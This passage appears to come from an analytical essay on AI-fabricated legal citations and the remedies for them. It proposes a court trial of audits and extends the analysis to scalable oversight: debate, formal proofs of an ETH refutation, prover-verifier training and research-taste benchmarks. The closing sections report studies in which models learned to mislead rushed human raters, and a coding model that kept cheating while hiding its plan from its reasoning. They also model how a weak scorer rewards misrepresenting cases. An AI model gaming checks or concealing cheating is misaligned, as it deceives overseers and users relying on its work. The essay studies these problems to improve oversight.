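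Random tax audits also cost more than they raise, according to Advani's estimates in *Who does and doesn't pay taxes*. He puts the later gain from each audit at £1,230, one and a half times the initial gain, for a total of about £2,050 against a cost of around £2,500. Targeted audits can raise much more than they cost. He attributes the later gains to what the tax authority learns about a person's income. Courts would mostly lack this benefit, because checking one brief reveals nothing about the cases cited in the next.

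Two other findings are more hopeful for courts. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, found that audits improved compliance among people who had made mistakes through confusion or inattention, but not among deliberate evaders. Norway's tax administration audited one item on tax returns at random for several years, and people who had got that item wrong reported more accurately for the next six years, although they faced no penalty. Lawyers who didn't know that a chatbot could invent cases are more like these taxpayers than like tax evaders, so an audit might teach them something that a fine on somebody else would not.

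The audit has to be thorough, though. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that face-to-face audits in the United States generally had strong positive effects on later compliance, while cheaper audits by mail sometimes reduced it, possibly because people who get through a shallow check learn how little it covers. Similarly, a court that audited filings only by looking up case names might teach filers that nobody reads the cases.

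The threat of an audit may matter more than its exact probability. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Information about audits led firms to pay more tax, but not in the way predicted by the standard model, in which people weigh the chance and cost of getting caught. The researchers suggest that the messages frightened firms and led them to neglect the probabilities. The filer's gamble rests on the same kind of model, so real lawyers may react more strongly to an announced audit than the $185 in the table implies.

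### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | What it changes | Who bears the cost | Whom it misses | Errors it leaves | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The loss if caught | The filer, plus court time for hearings | Filers who trust their tool or can't pay | Those nobody notices, especially misrepresented authorities | Weak, because rulings don't reveal the error rate |
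| Disclosure and certification rules | Nothing directly, though a specific certificate may prompt a check | Mostly honest filers | People who conceal AI use or sign out of habit | Potentially both kinds | Fairly good that few people disclose; indirect for certificates |
| Checking software | The cost of checking, and detection if opponents or courts run it | Whoever runs it, and filers who answer false flags | Filers who never run it, unless the court does | Many misrepresented authorities and overruled cases | Good in tests for nonexistent cases; no published results from routine court screening |
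| Random audits | Detection, and what audited filers believe about their tools | The court | Most filers in any one year, and probably determined cheats | Both kinds in filings outside the sample | Strong for taxes, absent for citations |

Screening citations and giving filers a chance to correct them looks like the best place to start, because it reaches people who don't know their citations are fabricated. Fee awards and a small random audit would cover some of what screening misses. But no court has measured how filers respond to these remedies, and a pilot study could do so fairly inexpensively.

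### A trial courts could run

A court system with electronic filing could randomly assign law firms and self-represented litigants to four groups for a year. All four groups would face the same penalties.

- One group files under the current rules.
- The second signs a statement that the filer opened every cited case in a legal database and found each quotation in it.
- The third receives an automatic list of citations that the system could not match, with three days to reply.
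- The fourth receives a letter announcing that the court will fully check one brief in ten and send the filer the result.

The court should assign whole firms rather than individual lawyers, because lawyers who share an office would tell one another about the letters. It should draw self-represented litigants separately, since they have less access to databases and may respond differently.

The main outcome would be the share of briefs that contain at least one fabricated citation when first submitted. The court would draw one brief at random from each filer, and checkers who did not know which group it came from would verify every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. They would check the third group's briefs again after the three days. The first check would show whether filers had become more careful, and the second would show whether the notice had removed the remaining errors.

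Checkers should also read the cited cases in a smaller sample, to see whether filers have replaced invented cases with real but irrelevant ones. The court should record how many hours filers and staff spend, and how many self-represented litigants miss a deadline because of a false flag.

The size of the trial depends on the error rate, which is unknown, so a pilot audit of 1,000 briefs should come first. If 2% of briefs contain a fabrication under the current rules, about 2,300 briefs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate is 0.2%, detecting a fall to 0.1% would take about 23,500 briefs per group. If software makes the first pass and people resolve its flags, checking 2,300 briefs of eleven citations each would take roughly 330 hours, based on the earlier estimate of 13 hours per 1,000 citations.

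Checkers would have to tell the judge about any fabrication before a ruling relied on it, even in the group under the current rules. This wouldn't affect the main result, because they would already have recorded the error. In the fourth group, the court could also compare the next briefs from audited and unaudited filers to see whether filers learn more from an audit than from the letter announcing it.

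Courts can test a rule by introducing it in some places before others, though they can't fairly draw lots over how harshly to punish two litigants in the same courthouse. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* reports that Judge Barksdale, of the federal trial court in central Florida, has proposed a nationwide rule to the committee on civil rules. If the committee adopts one, half the federal districts, chosen by lot, could start a year earlier than the rest. Comparing random samples of briefs, drawn the same way in every district, would then show what the rule had changed. Courts could test fee awards for opponents in the same way.

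## What carries over to claims that are costly to check

A trial like this could work because a checker can settle in minutes whether a cited case exists. AI systems also make claims that can't be settled without long expert work, new experiments or facts that are unavailable, such as a hundred-page proof or a forecast of how a future model will behave. If lawyers skip even a two-minute lookup, that is less reason for pessimism about checking these harder claims than it may seem.

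### A tempting argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. People often skip checks that take minutes and could prevent serious harm.
2. A check that takes weeks gives less protection for each hour of work.
3. People will therefore check costly claims even less often than they check citations.

The evidence that people often skip quick checks comes from published failures. Charlotin's database doesn't include lawyers who find an invented case and delete it, so "often" could mean half of all filers or one in a hundred. For claims that take a lot of work to check, the bias is in the opposite direction, because an error that nobody can prove never becomes a published failure. We could therefore learn little about how often people check by comparing the known failures of each kind.

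The premise about protection per hour holds only if the stakes stay the same. In the earlier example, a lawyer weighed a $600 check against an expected loss of $150. Suppose instead that a company could check an engineering claim for $50,000 and would lose $10 million if it were caught with an error. With the same 5% chance of an error and 30% chance of detection, skipping the check would cost $150,000 on average. The check is worth paying for, even though it costs more than 80 times as much as the lawyer's.

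High stakes can also lead people to volunteer to check a claim, though a routine motion in a landlord's dispute does not get that kind of attention. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a central assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) repeats Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that rely on ETH or a stronger version of it. A researcher in Vienna published a check of part of OpenAI's proof the next day, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

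However, stakes motivate only the people who would bear the loss or benefit from finding the error. If the company's customers would bear all but $100,000 of the damage, the company would lose only $1,500 on average by skipping the check, so it would not spend $50,000 on one. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that claims that are costly to check are likely to go unchecked when the harm falls on people who can't check them and nobody else benefits from checking. Some claims about the safety of AI models probably fit that description, since much of the harm from an error would fall on the public.

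### Checks that nobody runs and checks that nobody can run

Some checks don't happen because nobody bothers, and others because no known procedure would settle the question.

| Claim | What would settle it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese* starts at 925 F.3d 1339 | A lookup | Nobody runs the check |
| A hundred-page proof is correct | Months of expert reading, or a version that software can check | Few people have the skill and the time |
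| One research proposal is better than another | Carrying out both, and even then people may disagree about the value of the results | Nobody can do this before choosing |
| A future AI model will not deceive its supervisors | Facts about a model that does not exist yet | Nobody can run the check |

The record of invented citations contains a good deal of evidence on how trust in a tool, time pressure and shared responsibility lead people to skip a check they know how to make, but almost none on forecasts about future models. An expert with unlimited time and every incentive would still have to guess at those, and a larger fine for a wrong forecast wouldn't give the expert better information.

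The two problems are connected, though. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. Many of these methods replace a check that nobody can run with one that takes minutes. The lessons from the courts then apply, because someone still has to run the new check.

### Judging research without an answer key

Research proposals are a good example of claims that can't be checked by looking something up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their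 disagreements and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs had the same preference 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, the figure was 49%. Discussion did seem to help researchers recognise when they had good grounds for a preference. Among judgments made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%.

Baig and colleagues built the test from those confident judgments, keeping only the 92 pairs in which the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the answers on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Guessing would average 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General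 improvements in AI have therefore not reliably improved this kind of judgment.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, scores on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs. These faults look fixable, so the gap between models and people may shrink without a breakthrough in the models' judgment.

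The human figure of 77% also has limits. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The study's schedule supports the ten-minute estimate. More importantly, the figure measures agreement among researchers, who could all prefer a project that would fail. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

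Models do much better when an experiment can score their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval for the compute advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so its size is uncertain.

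The evidence is mixed on whether models are better at methods than at choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading scholar, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that models matched researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. This method counts a brilliant idea that nobody pursued as a miss, so it measures resemblance to human research more than quality. Each of the three studies had to use a substitute for an answer key, and the choice of substitute partly determined the result.

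### Penalties, certificates and software without a lookup

A penalty works only if somebody can later prove the error. That can take a long time even when many experts are interested. In 2015 the mathematician László Babai announced a fast method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. According to Novaknown, the result stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai repaired within days. Nobody should fine a mathematician for that kind of mistake, but the delay also matters for dishonest or careless claims, because a company that expects an error to surface in ten years may not worry much about it now.

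The penalty also has to fall on someone who will respond to it. Fines can influence the company that builds or sells a model, but the model has no money or licence to lose. Training serves the same purpose by giving bad answers lower scores, which makes them less likely. But it can discourage only the errors that the scorer detects.

Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, one point for a right answer and a penalty of three for a wrong one should make guessing better than abstaining only above 75% confidence. If the scorer catches only 30% of wrong answers and gives the rest full credit, a wrong answer scores an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and guessing is better than abstaining at any confidence above about 17%. Restoring the 75% threshold would take a penalty of about 12 points, which would be severe for any correct answer the scorer rejected by mistake.

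A certificate needs to state something that a reader could show to be false. "Every cited case exists" qualifies, but "this model is safe" doesn't, because the signer can usually argue about what "safe" meant. For claims that take a lot of work to check, it is better to certify the work done, such as who read which documents and which tests they ran. Anthropic, to its credit, did something similar when it disclosed that it knew of nobody who had checked the formal statement of its ETH result against the paper, so readers could see which check still needed doing.

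Software that checks claims needs a reference source. A citation checker compares a brief with a database of cases, and it still misses many authorities that the brief misrepresents. For a research proposal, the nearest thing to a database is a set of expert opinions, and the *TASTE* researchers often disagreed. Random audits carry over better. If settling a claim is expensive but possible, an organisation can settle a small random sample and use it to estimate the error rate for the rest.

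### Splitting a claim into parts

A person who can't judge a long argument may still be able to judge each step. The argument in *Mata* that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline depends on at least three smaller claims:

- *New Pentax Film* exists under the citation given.
- The court in that case accepted that a bankruptcy can pause the deadline.
- No court whose decisions bind the New York judge has held the opposite.

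A reader with the opinion could confirm the first two parts in minutes. The last part is false because of the Second Circuit's 1998 ruling. Leaving it off the list would have made a losing argument look fully checked. Splitting a claim therefore shifts some of the difficulty to writing a complete list. Somebody also has to check that the parts fit together, which nobody did when the AI coding teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment built unsafe medical software.

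OpenAI researchers tested step-by-step checking on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023). They trained one grading model on people's judgments of individual steps, and another only on whether the final answer was right. For each competition problem, each grader picked the solution it rated highest from many attempts. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other. The result is encouraging, but people could judge the steps in these problems fairly easily.

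Small errors also add up in a long argument. If an argument has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that the checker misses, there is only a 37% chance that every step is sound, assuming the errors are independent. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2021, when it trained a model to summarise books by summarising short sections and then summarising the summaries. People could judge each stage without reading the whole book, but readers who knew the books rated only about 5% of the final summaries as highly as a typical human one. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still necessary to check how the sections fit together.

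### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the best method for making long arguments easy to check. An author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. A reader who trusts the program only has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the author meant.

The refutation of ETH shows both what this method can do and what it leaves to people. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, in which a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and must determine whether some setting of the switches meets them all. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2^*n* attempts. ETH holds that there is some constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Refuting it requires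 an algorithm whose exponent falls below *cn* as *n* grows, however small *c* is.

OpenAI's paper gives such a method. Apart from a much smaller factor, its running time is 2 raised to a constant times *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The version that Lean checked is slightly weaker, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Novaknown correctly presents this as a gap between what OpenAI announced and what the machine checked, but both versions refute ETH because the fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This table ignores the constant and uses logarithms to base 2.

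| Number of switches | Fraction in the paper | Fraction in the Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 | 1.77 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 2^100,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.07 |

Nobody could have tested this result by running the method. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated that the method does no better than trying every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 switches and conditions. No computer's memory could hold such a problem, as he points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. A proof was the only possible evidence, and Lean made it checkable.

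Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose a careless author wrote "for every number of switches there is a fast method" instead of "there is one method that is fast for every number of switches". The careless version is true but almost worthless, because for any fixed number of switches the method could be a giant table listing the answer to every possible problem. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would think that ETH had been disproved. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) makes the same general point, that bugs in Lean are less of a worry than people or models translating a theorem into it incorrectly. The post links to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a Lean version failed to match the proof in ordinary language.

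The formal statement for OpenAI's proof is short, so reading it takes far less work than examining the full argument. Szeider read the statement and, one day after the announcement, published his confirmation that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Three complexity theorists, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, are examining the full argument. They have proposed a first meeting by the end of 2026, and a conference could follow in 2027.

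The title of Novaknown's article is therefore a little misleading about Anthropic, though the criticism has some force. Lean checked the steps of Anthropic's proof, and copies of the AI compared the formal version with the printed one. But Anthropic's notes, published with the proof, said that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says" and that the statement had been kept short so that a reader could check it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Anthropic had reduced months of expert work to a short reading task, but it published the result before anyone had done the reading, much as lawyers file briefs before anyone has looked up the cases.

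One solution is for people to settle the theorem statement before a model starts on the proof. On a discussion forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) described a proposal by Elliot Glazer to put each open problem in its own file. Anyone could then paste in a supposed solution and see whether it failed to run, changed the theorem or added an assumption. Rute thought this might be too specific to authors who can't run Lean themselves. But the same principle is useful for AI-written proofs, because a model that can't change the statement can't get credit for proving an easier theorem.

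Translating a proof into Lean used to be a serious obstacle. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short classic proof that relies on a computer being able to combine a few simple operations quickly. This is so obvious that Fortnow didn't mention it when he explained the proof in 2025, yet it is very complicated to prove in Lean. Between drafting the post and publishing it, he learned that OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a much harder result of this kind, and he added that readers should perhaps ignore the whole post. Formal proof is clearly getting easier fast. But many important claims have no agreed formal version, and that is a harder limit to overcome. To prove that a model will not deceive its users, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for Lean, and people would probably disagree about the definition.

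### Debate between models

Debate is a method for claims that people can't formalise. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models defend different answers to a question and point out flaws in each other's case. A person picks the winner, and training rewards it. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy.

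The judge doesn't need to check everything because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one small point. If one model cites *Varghese*, its opponent can tell the judge to look at page 1339 of volume 925, and that single lookup settles the dispute. Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with images of handwritten digits. A judging program that saw only six pixels of an image identified the digit 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them.

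Later experiments tested debate between language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two models argued over the answer to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Software marked whether each quotation appeared in the story, so the judges could easily check part of the evidence. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. Debate seems better at getting hidden information to a judge than at making up for a judge's weaker reasoning.

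Courts are already a kind of debate, and the citation record suggests that debaters may leave false claims unchallenged. Braun, the landlord's lawyer in *Nuvola*, never looked up his opponent's cases because he expected to win anyway. A model trained only to win could do the same. The judge would reach the right answer, but anyone who reused the losing side's claims could still repeat false ones. Rewarding debaters for each error they expose would help, though it might also encourage trivial objections.

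A dishonest debater can also hide an error in an argument too long to search. If one of 1,000 plausible steps is wrong, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the faulty one. The prover then has to show that some of these probabilities are wrong, and the process can repeat on smaller claims. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

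That is progress on the theory, but it assumes stability, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer much. This assumption is more plausible for a claim with many independent pieces of evidence than for a long proof, where one false step can invalidate the whole argument. Formal proof may therefore be better for mathematics, and debate for questions where evidence accumulates. With either method, a person has to settle the last small claim, which doesn't help if the dispute comes down to taste, as it might for two of the *TASTE* proposals.

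### Training a model to be checkable

Another approach is to make whoever writes an answer responsible for making it easy to check, as a rule requiring page numbers does with lawyers. In prover-verifier training, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions, and a weaker model (the verifier) learns to judge whether they are right. Researchers reward the prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In some rounds, they instead reward it for wrong solutions that convince the verifier, which teaches the verifier to resist tricks.

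Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only to get the right answer, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before the training. Training with a verifier made the solutions easier for people to judge correctly, even though the verifier was a program. However, the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers.

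The experiment required problems with known answers, which claims that are hard to check don't have. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relaxed this requirement in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs written in ordinary language, then used the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs. The verifier sometimes reported flaws that weren't there, so DeepSeek added another model to check its reports. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a difficult exam for university students. But mathematicians mostly agree about whether a proof is valid. With *TASTE*, a verifier would have to learn from researchers who often disagree, and a model trained on its scores might simply learn what those researchers like.

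### When errors move to where nobody looks

All of these methods will probably improve fastest on the claims that are easiest to check. Supervision may then shift errors into claims that are harder to check, because a lawyer or a model that has to produce something will turn to whatever passes the checks.

Even a training scorer that checks whether a cited case supports the claim can have this effect if it misses most misrepresented cases. Suppose a model has no real authority for a claim. An accepted citation scores 1, a rejected one scores −1, and reporting that no case exists scores 0. If the scorer catches every invented case but only 30% of misrepresented ones, an invented case scores −1, while a misrepresented one scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The model therefore scores highest by misrepresenting a real case.

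A rise in the proportion of errors that are misrepresented authorities isn't enough to show this effect. Suppose that 1,000 briefs contain 20 invented cases and 20 misrepresented ones, and that screening removes all the invented cases. Misrepresented authorities then rise from half of the errors to all of them, even though their number hasn't changed. Errors have moved only if that number rises above 20. The 933 recorded matters with misrepresented authorities don't show whether this has happened, because we don't know how many there would have been without pressure to avoid invented cases. In *LNU*, Sethi replaced two invented cases with real but irrelevant ones, which is a clear example of errors moving, but it involves only one lawyer.

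Other fields offer better evidence. In a 2005 paper, the economist Brian Jacob studied Chicago schools after the city attached serious consequences to test scores in mathematics and reading. He found that scores in those subjects rose sharply, but teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies, and younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that carried no consequences.

In two experiments on language models, training against a limited check similarly left errors in place and made them harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on the approval of people who had only a few minutes to judge each answer. The models did not get better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Baker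 and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often revealed its plan in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but eventually learned to leave the plan out.

Benchmarks provide weaker evidence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. Developers may have concentrated on abilities that are easy to score, but real work may also be harder than the tests. The same two explanations could account for the gap between *TasteVal* and *TASTE*.

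Researchers could measure the effect directly for citations by training two copies of a model on the same legal questions. One copy's scorer would check only whether cited cases exist, while the other's would also check whether they support the claims. Experts who did not know which copy wrote which answer would then read a random sample of the cited cases. The test should include questions with no supporting authority, where a model is most likely to misrepresent a real case. If the copy trained only on existence misrepresented more cases per answer than the original model did, the existence check would have shifted errors from fabrication to misrepresentation. If it misrepresented about as many, the check would have removed fabricated cases without increasing misrepresentation.
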